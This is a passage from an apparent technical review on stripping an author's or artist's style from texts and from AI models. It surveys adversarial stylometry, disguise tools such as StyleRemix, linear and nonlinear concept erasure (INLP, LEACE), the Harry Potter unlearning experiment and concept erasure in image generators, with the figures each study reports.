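The experiment's main weakness is that it changed the word counts without rewriting the essays. Removing nine uses of "on" from a table is easy, but removing them from Madison's sentences means finding other constructions, which add words of their own. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the meaning would survive.

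*Adversarial Stylometry* (2012), by Michael Brennan, Sadia Afroz and Rachel Greenstadt, was the first study to evaluate disguises in actual prose. People with no training in stylometry wrote passages of about 500 words while trying to hide their usual style, and the attribution methods of the time did roughly no better than guessing. Other passages, written to imitate a particular novelist, misled the methods up to 67% of the time. Putting a text through machine translation and back was not effective. The volunteers' results are impressive for so little effort, but they were composing new passages. This is easier than disguising an existing one, because a writer who can't find an uncharacteristic way to say something can say something else.

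### What a disguise costs

To be useful, a disguised text has to hide its author, keep the meaning and still read naturally. *StyleRemix* (Fisher, Hallinan and colleagues, 2024) measured all three for a method that rewrites text with a language model. The method scores an author on seven scales, including sentence length, use of function words (grammatical words such as "if" and "would"), formality and sarcasm. It finds the scales on which the author is furthest from the average of comparable authors, and rewrites the text to move it towards that average. The researchers trained a separate adapter (a small add-on to the model) to push writing in each direction on each scale.

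They tested the program on 14 authors in four groups: recent presidents' speeches, novels by Hemingway, Fitzgerald and Woolf, scholarly passages, and blogs. Before any rewriting, classifiers identified the authors with 94% accuracy on average. The table shows the relative fall in accuracy for the best version of the program in each group. It also gives automatic scores out of 100 for how much content survived and how grammatical the result was.

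| Group | Fall in classifier accuracy | Content kept | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 41.2% | 77.3 | 66.5 |
| Novels | 35.6% | 72.9 | 63.5 |
| Scholarly passages | 11.5% | 68.8 | 44.7 |
| Blogs | 42.0% | 74.2 | 65.3 |

Even after the rewriting, the classifier for novels would still have named the right novelist about 60% of the time if it started near the average of 94%, compared with 33% for guessing among three. The rewriting damaged the prose of the scholarly passages more than it reduced the classifier's accuracy on them. Simply asking a language model to rewrite these passages kept about 90% of the content by the same measure, with much better grammar, but hardly disguised them.

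Other methods show the same trade-off more clearly. Translating the text from English to German to French and back to English kept 84 to 93% of the content but lowered accuracy by at most about 10%. JamDec, an earlier program that generates many rewrites from the text's keywords and filters them, lowered accuracy on blogs by 56.4%, more than StyleRemix did, but its content score was only 45.1. In one example, it replaced Barack Obama's remark that he was no longer just a candidate with general sentiments about the people who built the country. Fisher and colleagues also found that changing more features helped only up to a point. When they combined five or more adapters, grammar scores fell by about 16% on average.

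Human judges were easier to satisfy than classifiers. When Fisher and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare original and rewritten texts, StyleRemix scored 83 out of 100 for hiding the style. An ordinary rewrite by Llama 3, a small general-purpose language model, scored 80, although it had lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 2 to 22%. People apparently felt that the style had gone when most of the statistical evidence was still there. The opposite should also be possible, since a reader might recognise Hemingway in a story whose common words all occur at average rates. Whether a style has been removed therefore depends partly on who is looking for it. Rutkowski and the novelists presumably care more about what people recognise, but a classifier detects more of what is left.

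Stronger classifiers would probably find more, since Fisher and colleagues trained theirs only on the original texts. An investigator who knew which program had disguised a text could train a classifier on that program's output, and a program that makes predictable changes can then lose much of its effect. In one published example, StyleRemix turned a chatty blog post into stiff, formal prose that used "significantly" twice in one sentence. The blogger's style was gone, but the new style was also conspicuous. Every text uses common words at some rate, so removing one style from it means giving it another, even if the new style is only an average.

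The language models in these tests are now old. Newer ones should be better at rewriting, but they also seem to be better at recognising authors. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* describes several cases in which AI identified the writer of unpublished text, though it calls the evidence anecdotal. The blogger dynomight drafted an essay on the subject in mid-2025 and, on publishing it about a year later, remarked that language models had become much better at guessing authors. Neither is a controlled test, and a model that recognises a well-known blogger may be relying on the subject and opinions as much as on the prose.

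### Style and topic

If a classifier recognises an author by subject, removing the features it relies on would remove the subject and might leave the style intact. Mosteller and Wallace worried from the start about confusing subject with style. The word "war" appears often in an essay about armies and hardly at all in one about voting, whoever wrote it, so they looked for words whose rates vary little between subjects.

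They also tested how much this mattered. In a simpler companion analysis, they chose words using half of the essays whose author was known, then tried them on the other half, measuring how many standard deviations separated the two authors' average scores. "Upon" separated them by 3.3 on the first half and 3.8 on the second. For the common function words, the separation fell from 3.5 to 2.5. For the more meaningful words, such as "innovation", "language", "vigor" and "voice", it fell from 2.7 to 0.9, and for "destruction", which they had marked as especially risky, it fell from 1.3 to 0.3. The meaningful words had looked like good evidence of authorship mainly because of the topics of the first half of the essays.

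Function words are safer, but they still depend partly on topic. Mosteller and Wallace warn against pronouns and auxiliary verbs in particular. The "he" and "she" that separated Hawthorne's two novels support their warning, because those words reflect the main characters more than they reflect Hawthorne.

Koppel and colleagues directly tested whether style can be separated from topic, using letters in which three twentieth-century rabbis answered legal questions. Each rabbi had written about ritual, business and family law, so the researchers could hold either the author or the topic constant. As they removed words, accuracy stayed high when they compared different rabbis on the same topic, but fell when they compared one rabbi's letters on different topics. So a few of the common words distinguished topics, and a much larger number distinguished authors. This is good evidence that style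 and topic are largely separable in one kind of formal prose, at least for a method that looks only at common words. The result might not hold for writers whose style changes with their subject.

Newer methods train a neural network instead of starting from a list of words. The network turns each text into a list of numbers, called a representation or style vector, and learns to give similar vectors to texts by the same person. It can use anything that helps, and topic often does, since people tend to write about the same things. Khan, Wang and colleagues (2023) use several such networks in *Learning to Generate Text in Arbitrary Writing Styles*. They trained one on comments by a million Reddit users, each of whom had written at least 100. Anna Wegmann and colleagues developed another in 2022, using topic labels during training to make its vectors less sensitive to topic. Khan and colleagues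 also cite Andrew Wang and others (2023) as showing that such vectors distinguish authors by their writing style. Even if that is right, the vectors may also contain a good deal of information about topic.

Khan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about content words from a system designed to rewrite a text in another author's style while keeping its meaning. The system repeatedly blanks out a couple of words, fills the gap, and tends to keep the change if the result is closer to the target style vector without moving too far from the original. They suspected that nouns contribute little to style, and the results improved when they prevented the system from changing any. The system could evidently make most of the necessary style changes through other words, although part of the improvement may have come from preserving the meaning better. When they asked for text halfway between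 two authors' vectors, the rates of capital letters and punctuation also fell in between, which suggests that the vectors record ordinary stylistic habits.

If Goodman is right that a historian's preference for battles can be part of the historian's style, then a method that discards the word "war" discards some of the style along with the topic. Stylometrists have good reasons to discard such words, because they want to identify an author even when the subject changes. But they succeed in separating style from topic partly because they count only the separable part as style. A novelist who objects to imitations may be thinking of both that part and the part tied to topic.

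### From texts to abilities

The evidence is fairly encouraging for a single text. Each word has only one rate in a text, so hiding Madison's style does change some of that text's ingredients, but it changes few of them and doesn't have to eliminate any word. This is hard in practice because the changes have to be spread over many ordinary words, and each change makes it somewhat harder to preserve the meaning or the grammar. Existing programs don't make enough changes to defeat a good classifier without damaging the prose.

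A model, however, has no single rate for "upon". It can use the word three times per thousand words in one essay and not at all in the next. If it lost Hamilton's style, it could still match any one of his rates, but not all of them together. None of these studies tests such a loss. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt's volunteers hid their styles for a few hundred words and presumably went back to writing as usual.

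Removing a style from a text can depend on being able to produce it. Before disguising an author, StyleRemix measures how that author differs from others, and the same measurements would help an imitator. Khan and colleagues use essentially one system for both disguise and imitation. It converts only a few hundred words of an author's writing into a style vector, and a small extra network then steers an ordinary language model without changing its weights. So a model may be able to imitate an author without having stored anything about them, as long as it has the ingredients of the style and somebody supplies the profile.

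Stylometry offers a better way to check whether a model has lost a style than looking for a few trademark words in its output, since a model could drop those words and keep the rest of the profile. A stricter test would be to have the edited model imitate the author on several subjects, then use unmasking to compare the results with the author's real work. If the style is gone, a classifier should still tell the two apart after the most useful words are removed, about as easily as it could if the imitations came from a writer who had never read the author. A sudden collapse in accuracy would mean that the model had changed only the surface of its imitation.

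## Removing a style from a language model

A language model's activations for a text at a given layer can be treated as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The average point for texts in one style may differ from the average for other texts. If so, the direction from one average to the other represents the style. Researchers can try to remove the style by removing that direction from the activations while the model runs, or by fine-tuning the weights.

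### A style as a direction

*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to find such a direction. Researchers run the model on texts in the target style and on contrasting texts. The difference between the two sets' average activations at each layer is called a style vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes, known as steering, pushes the output towards the style.

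Evidence of style appears throughout these networks. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) describes simple classifiers that distinguished users' own texts from neutral versions. Given one text of each kind, the classifiers would rank the pair correctly more than 85% of the time at every layer, and they did best in the later layers. However, a model wrote the neutral versions, so the classifiers may partly have detected machine writing.

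The ingredients of a style seem to be present in a model even if it hasn't been trained to recognise authors. In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) looked for word length, punctuation and function-word frequency in small models that compare texts. They could read these features about equally well at every layer, even in an off-the-shelf search model. Yet some of the models trained on authorship were four times as good as others at finding texts by the same author, depending only on how they compared two texts. By swapping activations between texts one layer at a time, they found that some models assembled the evidence of authorship by the middle layers and others did so later. A feature can therefore be readable at a layer where the model doesn't use it.

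One direction may not be enough to capture an author's style. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) had a model rewrite samples of an author's prose so that one aspect, such as tone, syntax or figurative language, became its opposite, and derived a direction for each aspect. An author's directions shared a large common component. After this component was removed, the remainder still averaged 63% of a direction's original length, and 60% of the pairs of remainders pointed in partly opposite directions.

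The remainders mattered for imitation. Steering with the common component alone scored 0.267 on an automatic measure of style. Adding the remainders raised the score to 0.339, and adding them in reverse lowered it to 0.153. Erasing only the common component would therefore probably leave some of the style behind, although Tran and colleagues tested adding styles, not erasing them. They also warn that the common component may partly reflect the model that wrote the variants.

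The same experiment shows that some ingredients are hard to isolate even in text. When Tran and colleagues asked for a change of vocabulary, a second model judged vocabulary the most changed aspect in 98.5% of the rewrites. The figure for structure was 25.5%, because reorganising an argument also tends to change its tone and wording. Beyond a certain steering strength, the text stopped getting closer to the author's style and its meaning deteriorated sharply.

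### Removing one direction after another

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It resembles the unmasking procedure from stylometry, but removes directions instead of words:

1. Train a linear classifier to tell the style from other writing. A linear classifier multiplies each activation number by a weight and adds up the results.
2. Treat the weights as a direction, and subtract from every activation its component along that direction. For a direction w of length 1, the activation x becomes x − (w·x)w, and the classifier has nothing left to read.
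3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it does no better than guessing.

The repetition is necessary because several directions can each reveal part of the same concept. But every round also removes dimensions that may hold other information. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that a classifier trained to find one concept also gives weight to features that merely correlate with it. For a style, those features are likely to include its ingredients.

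Choosing a better direction can avoid most of the repetition. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared INLP with a single projection that removes the difference between the two groups' averages. In word representations, one such projection made gender about as hard for linear classifiers to detect as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it disturbed the relations between other words less.

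### LEACE and its guarantee

*LEACE* (2023) turned the idea of equal averages into an exact method, least-squares concept erasure. Among all edits that multiply the activations by a fixed matrix and add a constant, it finds the one that hides the concept from linear classifiers with the smallest average change. The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average activation. W "whitens" the activations, which means that it rescales and rotates them until every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula then subtracts that part from the original activation. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether Hemingway wrote the text, it removes at most one direction. If the activations are already centred on zero and white, LEACE simply subtracts the component along the style vector,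 as *MidSteer* (2026) proves.

The guarantee holds because the edit gives both groups of texts the same average activation. Researchers train classifiers to minimise a loss, a penalty for wrong or overconfident predictions. The usual losses are convex, which means that a linear classifier's average loss on a group of texts is never lower than its loss on the group's average activation. Since the two averages are equal, the classifier can do no better than giving every text the same prediction. *LEACE* also proves the converse, that if no linear classifier can beat a constant prediction, the averages must be equal.

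This guarantee covers loss but not accuracy. Suppose nine of an author's ten texts score 1, the tenth scores −9, and everyone else's texts score 0. Both groups average zero, but a cutoff at 0.5 correctly classifies 90% of the author's texts and all of the others. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about measures that rank texts.

In practice, the edit can do little damage. *LEACE* reports a test on short biographies in which its method removed the subject's gender from a model's activations. A linear classifier could then do no better than guess the gender, but accuracy at predicting the subject's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. In another test, which removed a word's part of speech (18 categories), LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Another method, INLP, removed 360 over 20 rounds and still left the categories partly readable.

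### What erasure costs an ingredient

The cost to an ingredient depends on how strongly it correlates with the style. Let S be the style and I an ingredient, both rescaled to have an average of zero and a variance of 1, and let ρ be their correlation. The ingredient can then be split into a part that follows the style and a part that doesn't:

I = ρS + √(1 − ρ²)E

Here E has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with S. Now take any readout R of the erased activations that is uncorrelated with the style. The first part of I contributes nothing to its correlation with R, so

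corr(R, I) = √(1 − ρ²) × corr(R, E) ≤ √(1 − ρ²)

because no correlation exceeds 1. An ingredient that was perfectly readable before the erasure has the following limits after it:

| Correlation with the style | Highest correlation a readout can keep |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 |

An example with invented numbers applies this to a diffuse style. Suppose that a style S has 100 ingredients, each correlated 0.1 with S and otherwise independent of the others. One ingredient alone is almost useless for predicting the style. But in the sum of all 100, the style's contributions add up to 10S, while the independent parts largely cancel and have a combined variance of only 99. The sum's correlation with the style is 10/√(100 + 99), or about 0.71, which is enough to predict the style fairly well. Yet erasing the style leaves each ingredient up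 to 0.995 of its readability. If the activations record only these 100 ingredients, LEACE subtracts their average from each one, and each keeps 0.99 of its readability.

By contrast, if a single ingredient correlated 0.9 with the style, it could keep at most 0.44. Linear erasure therefore preserves the ingredients better when the style is diffuse. When someone disguises a text, a style spread over many common words is harder to remove because each word needs its own change, whereas LEACE makes all the small changes at once.

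However, erasure does remove the combination of ingredients that makes up the style, and other writers' styles may depend on a similar combination. In the same illustration, if a second author shares 80 of the 100 tendencies and has the reverse of the other 20, a readout of that author's profile after erasure would correlate with its original value at only about 0.69. Real ingredients also correlate with one another, for example short sentences with a lack of subordinate clauses, so the damage is unlikely to spread this evenly.

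Protecting a chosen ingredient does not overcome the limit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a method that hides a concept from linear classifiers while preserving the activations' covariance with a chosen task. Covariance depends on scale, so a method can preserve it by amplifying whatever is left. If the style and the ingredient have a correlation of 0.9, a readout that previously tracked the ingredient perfectly would have to more than double in scale to keep the same covariance with it, and its correlation with the ingredient could still be no higher than 0.44.

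Language models use some features so widely that even the smallest edit that removes one makes their predictions much worse. *LEACE* reports an experiment that removed part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this raised the error in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing randomly chosen directions left it at 0.69. Part of speech is an ingredient of every style, so a removal method that treated it as part of one author's style would damage the other styles too.

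The correlation also depends on which texts researchers compare. Short sentences would correlate strongly with Hemingway in a collection of his work and Henry James's, but much less in one full of other terse writers. Including texts that have the ingredient but not the style should therefore reduce the damage. The retain set serves a similar purpose in fine-tuning.

### Nonlinear readers

Two styles can have equal averages and still be distinguishable. For example, a writer might alternate between very short and very long sentences but have the same average sentence length as everyone else. A linear score based on length can't separate this writer from the others, but a nonlinear classifier can detect lengths far from the average in either direction. A model's layers are also nonlinear, so the model may be able to use information that a linear classifier misses.

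*LEACE* conjectures that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, it is intractable to stop every nonlinear classifier from detecting a concept without damaging other information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) called the problem largely open and warned that nonlinear edits may harm unrelated information. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) showed that suitable classifiers could still partly recover concepts after earlier nonlinear methods had been applied. The paper's own method, Obliviator, changes the activations gradually and tracks how much useful information is lost. It lost less on more capable models, whose activations separated the concepts better. This is encouraging for newer models, though the concepts tested were social attributes such as gender, not styles.

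In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) prove when complete erasure is possible. They train one network to turn the activations into an erased version that is statistically independent of the concept, and a second to rebuild the original activations from the erased version plus a label for the concept. If the independence is complete and the rebuilding is perfect, no model, linear or nonlinear, can detect the concept in the erased version, and all other information is kept.

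The proof assumes that everything else is independent of the concept. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that, without this independence, it is impossible to erase the concept perfectly and preserve everything else perfectly. The assumption fails for a style, because its ingredients are almost never independent of it. In their simulations, small departures from independence did only a little harm, which again favours diffuse styles.

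Suppose that a style and an ingredient each occur in half of all texts. If erased activations reveal nothing about the style, the information they retain about the ingredient can't exceed the uncertainty about the ingredient that remains once the style is known. This limit applies to any erasure method, including nonlinear ones. If the style and the ingredient are both present or both absent in 55% of texts, a correlation of 0.1, the activations can retain at most 0.99 of the one bit of information about the ingredient. If they match in 95% of texts, a correlation of 0.9, the limit falls to 0.29 bits.

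Even perfectly erasing a style from a model's activations would not remove the model's ability to write in it. The edit operates only while the model runs, and anyone who controls the model can switch it off. Even with the edit on, a user could ask for the style's ingredients one by one, because the model still has them.

### The Harry Potter experiment

*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) is the best-known early attempt to remove a body of writing from a model by changing its weights. Eldan and Russinovich wanted Llama 2, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model, to behave as if it had never read the Harry Potter books. Simply reversing the training would have damaged the model's grasp of the books' ingredients, such as ordinary phrases. In a sentence where Harry introduces himself, penalising the model for predicting "Harry" would mostly teach it to misunderstand the words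 "my name is".

Eldan and Russinovich instead asked what a model that hadn't read the books would predict, and estimated the answer in two ways. First, they trained a copy of the model further on the books and noted which words became more likely. Those words were probably specific to Harry Potter, so they lowered their scores:

generic score = original score − α × (increase in score after the extra training)

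Here α sets the strength, and decreases in score count as zero. Second, they had GPT-4 list about 1,500 distinctive expressions and suggest generic replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They then ran the original model on the altered text to get its predictions.

They combined the two estimates and fine-tuned the model to make the generic predictions on the original text. They aimed to break the link between Harry Potter and magic while leaving the model able to write about both. On 300 prompts, the model's score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Its scores on seven general benchmarks fell by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. When asked for a short story in the style of Harry Potter, the model now began with a dark and stormy night instead of a young wizard.

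Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks themselves and published the model so that others could look for more. *The Boy Who Survived* (Shostack, 2024) reports two explicit mentions of Harry Potter and two near misses from only ten queries. One answer correctly traced "muggle" to the Harry Potter series but named Terry Pratchett as the series' author. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) quotes one answer stating that the series does not exist and another calling one of the books a mystery novel by Chris Moriarty. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that questions in Russian easily brought back correct facts after unlearning, so the links had become unreliable in English but were not gone.

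These tests covered facts and names, the most conspicuous part of the books. Replacing "Hogwarts" with "Mystic Academy" leaves J. K. Rowling's sentences almost intact, including the common-word frequencies that stylometry relies on. The fine-tuning therefore included little that would make the model lose her prose style. Eldan and Russinovich suspected that the books' distinctive vocabulary had made their task easier, and doubted that the method would work as well on more abstract content.

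### Attempts on an author's style

Direct attempts to make a language model unlearn an author's style are rare. Some research on unlearning authors, including work on the common benchmark TOFU, is about forgetting facts about them rather than their style. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives the example of a question about which language an author writes in.

The closest attempt is by Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*. They translated passages by 11 Dutch authors from before 1900 into English and modern Dutch, and fine-tuned a small model to reproduce them. They then used negative preference optimisation to make it unlearn about 130 of the roughly 500 passages, covering all of some authors' books in the collection but only particular books by others. Another language model scored the outputs from 0 to 1 for similarity to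 the originals in writing style and narrative voice.

| Stage | Passages to unlearn | Passages to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, English | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Before fine-tuning, Dutch | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| After fine-tuning, both languages | 0.97–1.00 | 0.97–0.99 |
| After unlearning, both languages | 0.25–0.35 | 0.83–0.86 |

The removal looks largely successful and fairly selective, though much of the fall may simply reflect that the fine-tuned model had been reciting the passages almost word for word and then stopped. The remaining similarity may also come partly from the questions rather than leftover style. Scharrenberg and Sun gave the original model general scenarios, but gave the later versions the training questions, which mention the passages' characters and events and ask for the style.

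A further problem is that much the same language models translated all 11 authors, so some of what distinguished their prose had probably been lost before the experiment began. The model had also learned the material in a brief round of fine-tuning, whereas a commercial model is exposed to a famous author's work throughout its training, along with the work of critics and imitators. Scharrenberg and Sun did not test whether the unlearned model could write a new story in an author's style, or whether it could still use the ingredients of that style elsewhere.

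## Removing an artist's style from an image generator

Researchers have tested style removal much more often on image generators than on language models. A user can request a painter's style by name, and a viewer or a classifier can judge the result almost at once. Most of these experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model that is easy to modify but well behind today's best generators.

### Training a model to avoid a name

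The usual starting point is Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. It needs the artist's name but none of the artist's pictures. At each step, the model predicts the noise to take away, and ESD changes that prediction when the prompt contains the name:

1. Make a frozen copy of the model.
2. Have the model that is being edited begin a picture from the artist's name and stop partway.
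3. Have the frozen copy predict the noise in that unfinished picture twice, once with the name and once with no prompt. The difference is what the name contributes.
4. Train the edited model, when it receives the name, to predict the no-prompt noise minus that contribution. Repeat for 1,000 updates.

If ε* is the frozen copy's prediction, x the unfinished picture and t the step, the training target is

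target = ε*(x, t) − η[ε*(x, name, t) − ε*(x, t)]

where η sets the strength and is usually 1. The formula comes from asking for a new model in which

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(artist | x)^η

so that a picture becomes less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the artist. Any ingredient that hints at the artist strengthens this association, so the penalty falls on shared ingredients as well as on the style.

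When η is 1, ESD trains the model so that the artist's name shifts the prediction as far as it did before, but in the opposite direction. A model that had never seen the name would presumably ignore it, so ESD does not train the model to behave as if it had never learned the style. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes between guiding a model away from a concept and destroying the concept, and ESD's target is clearly a form of guidance.

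How much this harms the ingredients depends on which weights ESD changes. The encoded prompt influences the picture through the model's cross-attention layers. The ESD-x version changes only those layers, while ESD-u changes the rest of the network. When Gandikota and colleagues removed Van Gogh with ESD-u, pictures in other artists' styles also lost aspects of his style. ESD-x largely avoided this because it changes how the model responds to his name. But since ESD-x leaves the rest of the network unchanged, there is reason to doubt that the style is gone.

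The effect of ESD-x extends somewhat beyond the exact words erased. In one test, the researchers erased paraphrases such as "Parisian Iron Lady" and then asked for the Eiffel Tower by name. The tower appeared in 38 of 100 pictures on average, down from 79.

### What viewers saw

Gandikota and colleagues also asked 13 people to judge the results for four contemporary artists and one manga series. Each participant saw five genuine works and one other picture, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it.

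| Further picture | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Genuine work by the same artist | 3.85 |
| Genuine work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| Imitation by the original model | 3.21 |
| Imitation after ESD-x erased the artist | 1.12 |
| Imitation after ESD-x erased a different artist | 2.92 |

By this test the removal succeeded and had little effect on the other styles. Their score fell from 3.21 to 2.92, and the margins of error overlap. Two methods that steer each picture away from the artist without changing the weights did worse on both counts. They left the erased artist's score at 2.00 and 2.22 and lowered the other styles' score to 2.50 and 2.44.

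However, 1.12 is suspiciously low, since similar artists, who share many of the ingredients, scored 3.16. The ESD-x pictures looked like the work of somebody quite different, as the mirror-image target would suggest. If ESD-x had removed only what was personal to the artist, one might expect the pictures to look like the work of somebody similar. The ingredients were still available under other artists' names, but the model no longer used them when prompted with the erased artist's name.

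The results for other styles look worse on an automatic measure of visual difference. Across ten erasures, pictures in the erased style changed by 0.38 on average and pictures in other styles by 0.21. Some of the change in other styles will be harmless, since the measure also counts differences such as a tree that has moved.

ESD can also target a single painting if it trains on the painting itself instead of on pictures the model makes. Erasing *The Starry Night* this way had little effect on Van Gogh's style or on other paintings the model had memorised. Erasing several paintings together began to alter other memorised paintings, but pictures that were not artworks hardly changed.

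### Rewriting what a name means

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) dispensed with training altogether in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*. Their method, UCE, relies on the fact that cross-attention layers multiply the encoded prompt by fixed matrices. To erase the painter Kelly McKernan, UCE alters these matrices so that the name produces what the word "art" used to produce. It chooses the new matrix W that minimises

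Σ(erased names) ‖Wc − W_old c*‖² + Σ(kept names) ‖Wc − W_old c‖²

where c is the encoding of a name and c* is the encoding of its replacement. Both terms are squared errors, so the best W has an exact formula, and the edit takes less than a minute.

The second sum is a retain set, which can move damage around as well as prevent it. Suppose the erased name has the encoding e = 0.8p + 0.6q, where p is the encoding of a protected artist, q is a direction at right angles to p, and both have length 1. To change the output for e but not for p, the edit has to change the output for q. The smallest such edit changes the output for q by 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as much as it changes the output for e. If the two artists are closer, with e = 0.98p + 0.2q, the factor is 5. Protecting a close neighbour can therefore increase the harm to any unprotected name whose encoding contains some of q.

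Gandikota and colleagues tested how many artists UCE could erase from a list of 1,000 while protecting the rest. To measure the damage to unrelated images, they generated pictures from captions of everyday photographs and used CLIP, a separate model that compares pictures with text, to score how well each picture matched its caption.

| Artists erased | Match to caption (higher is better) | Distance from real photographs (lower is better) |
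|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 1 | 31.35 | 14.37 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

The model still produced decent pictures of ordinary scenes after 100 artists had been removed, but it no longer could by the time 500 had been removed. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports erasing up to 1,000 artists by editing the text encoder instead. It describes artist styles as less challenging to erase, requiring changes to fewer of the encoder's layers. That is plausible, because changing what a name means is a modest task, but it gives little evidence of whether the rest of the model can still produce images in the style.

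### What else is lost

Several benchmarks check for this kind of collateral damage. UnlearnCanvas tests separately whether a model that has lost one style can still produce other styles and whether it can still draw objects. EraseBench, presented in *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025), focuses on the concepts most at risk. It tests whether the model can still produce the styles of artists such as Cézanne and Bernard after Van Gogh is erased, or tigers and cheetahs after "cat" is erased.

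Amara and colleagues compared five methods: ESD, UCE, Receler, AdvUnlearn and MACE. Receler and AdvUnlearn both train against attacks. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) classes MACE among the methods that weaken a concept in the cross-attention layers. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the requested artist or object, as a percentage.

| Method | Erased artist | Similar artists | Similar objects, after erasing an object |
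|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 69.0 | 85.0 |
| UCE | 21.1 | 61.0 | 82.7 |
| MACE | 20.2 | 49.2 | 66.4 |
| ESD | 15.1 | 40.3 | 65.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 14.5 | 27.4 | 64.3 |
| Receler | 8.7 | 22.8 | 65.4 |

Methods that removed the target artist more thoroughly always did more harm to similar artists. In one example, erasing Degas visibly changed the model's imitation of Mary Cassatt. Receler left similar artists recognisable only a third as often as before. For objects, the four methods other than UCE all did about the same damage to similar objects, even though ESD left the erased object recognisable three times as often as Receler did. This is some evidence that neighbouring styles are harder to separate than neighbouring objects, though it comes from only five methods.

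Adding neighbouring concepts to the retain set only partly protected them when Amara and colleagues erased "cat". As they added tigers and panthers one at a time, the model's images of these neighbours improved but remained worse than before the erasure, and the model gradually began generating cats again. Redirecting Van Gogh to "Post-Impressionism" instead of to an empty prompt did not reliably help either.

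Erasing a concept can also damage a model's ability to combine ingredients. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) gave prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog" to models edited to remove nudity. The results are only suggestive here because nudity is not a style. ESD and UCE both removed about 93% of the nudity, but ESD lowered the score for putting the right colours on the right objects by 27%, whereas UCE lowered it by less than 2%. A model that fails this test may still be able to produce green and brown, but it has become worse at using them where the prompt asks. An ingredient is usable only if the model can do both.

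Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between removal and composition, and the most aggressive methods ruined the model. But at least for nudity, thorough removal did not require general damage. A method called ACE removed 99.5% of the nudity with no average loss on either of their two composition tests, although its scores for spatial layout fell.

### How widely a style is spread through the model

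Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* that styles are the wrong kind of target for these methods, because a style is less compact inside the model than an object. To test this, they erased each of 73 artist styles, 100 objects and 100 celebrities with *SPEED* (2025), a closed-form method similar to UCE. They kept only the cases in which a classifier then recognised the concept less than 3% of the time.

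They then went back to the original model and replaced just one of its 16 cross-attention layers with the edited version, measuring how much weaker the concept became. Repeating this for each layer gave every layer a share, p, of the total effect. Their measure of dispersion is

N = 1 / (16 × Σp²)

which is 1 if all the layers contribute equally and 1/16 if a single layer does everything.

| | Styles | Objects | Celebrities |
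|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 0.702 | 0.635 | 0.229 |
| Share of the top layer | 0.209 | 0.262 | 0.724 |
| Share of the top three | 0.484 | 0.539 | 0.836 |
| Share of the top five | 0.658 | 0.700 | 0.893 |

Multiplying the dispersion by 16 gives the equivalent number of equally important layers, which is about 11 for a style, 10 for an object and 4 for a celebrity. Styles are the most dispersed, as Zhang and colleagues say, but their dispersion is only 0.067 higher than that of objects, while that of objects is 0.406 higher than that of celebrities. If being spread over many layers makes a concept hard to remove cleanly, objects should be nearly as hard to remove as styles.

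There are also reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Zhang and colleagues used a face recogniser for the celebrities and CLIP for the other two groups, and this difference may explain part of the larger gap. The dispersion and the shares for styles cannot both be averages over the same concepts. If five layers carried 65.8% of the effect on average, the average dispersion could not exceed about 0.69, which is below the reported figure. The dispersion figures may be medians. The experiment also shows where SPEED's edits take effect, which may not be where the model stores a style.

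### How far the damage spreads

The same researchers measured how damage spread to other concepts when they erased 50 styles and 50 objects. For each target, they looked at eight near concepts, eight at a middle distance and eight far ones. When the target was the Art Nouveau artist Alphonse Mucha, "vintage theatrical poster" was near and "pop art screenprint" was far. They scored the damage by combining changes in a picture's content with changes in its style.

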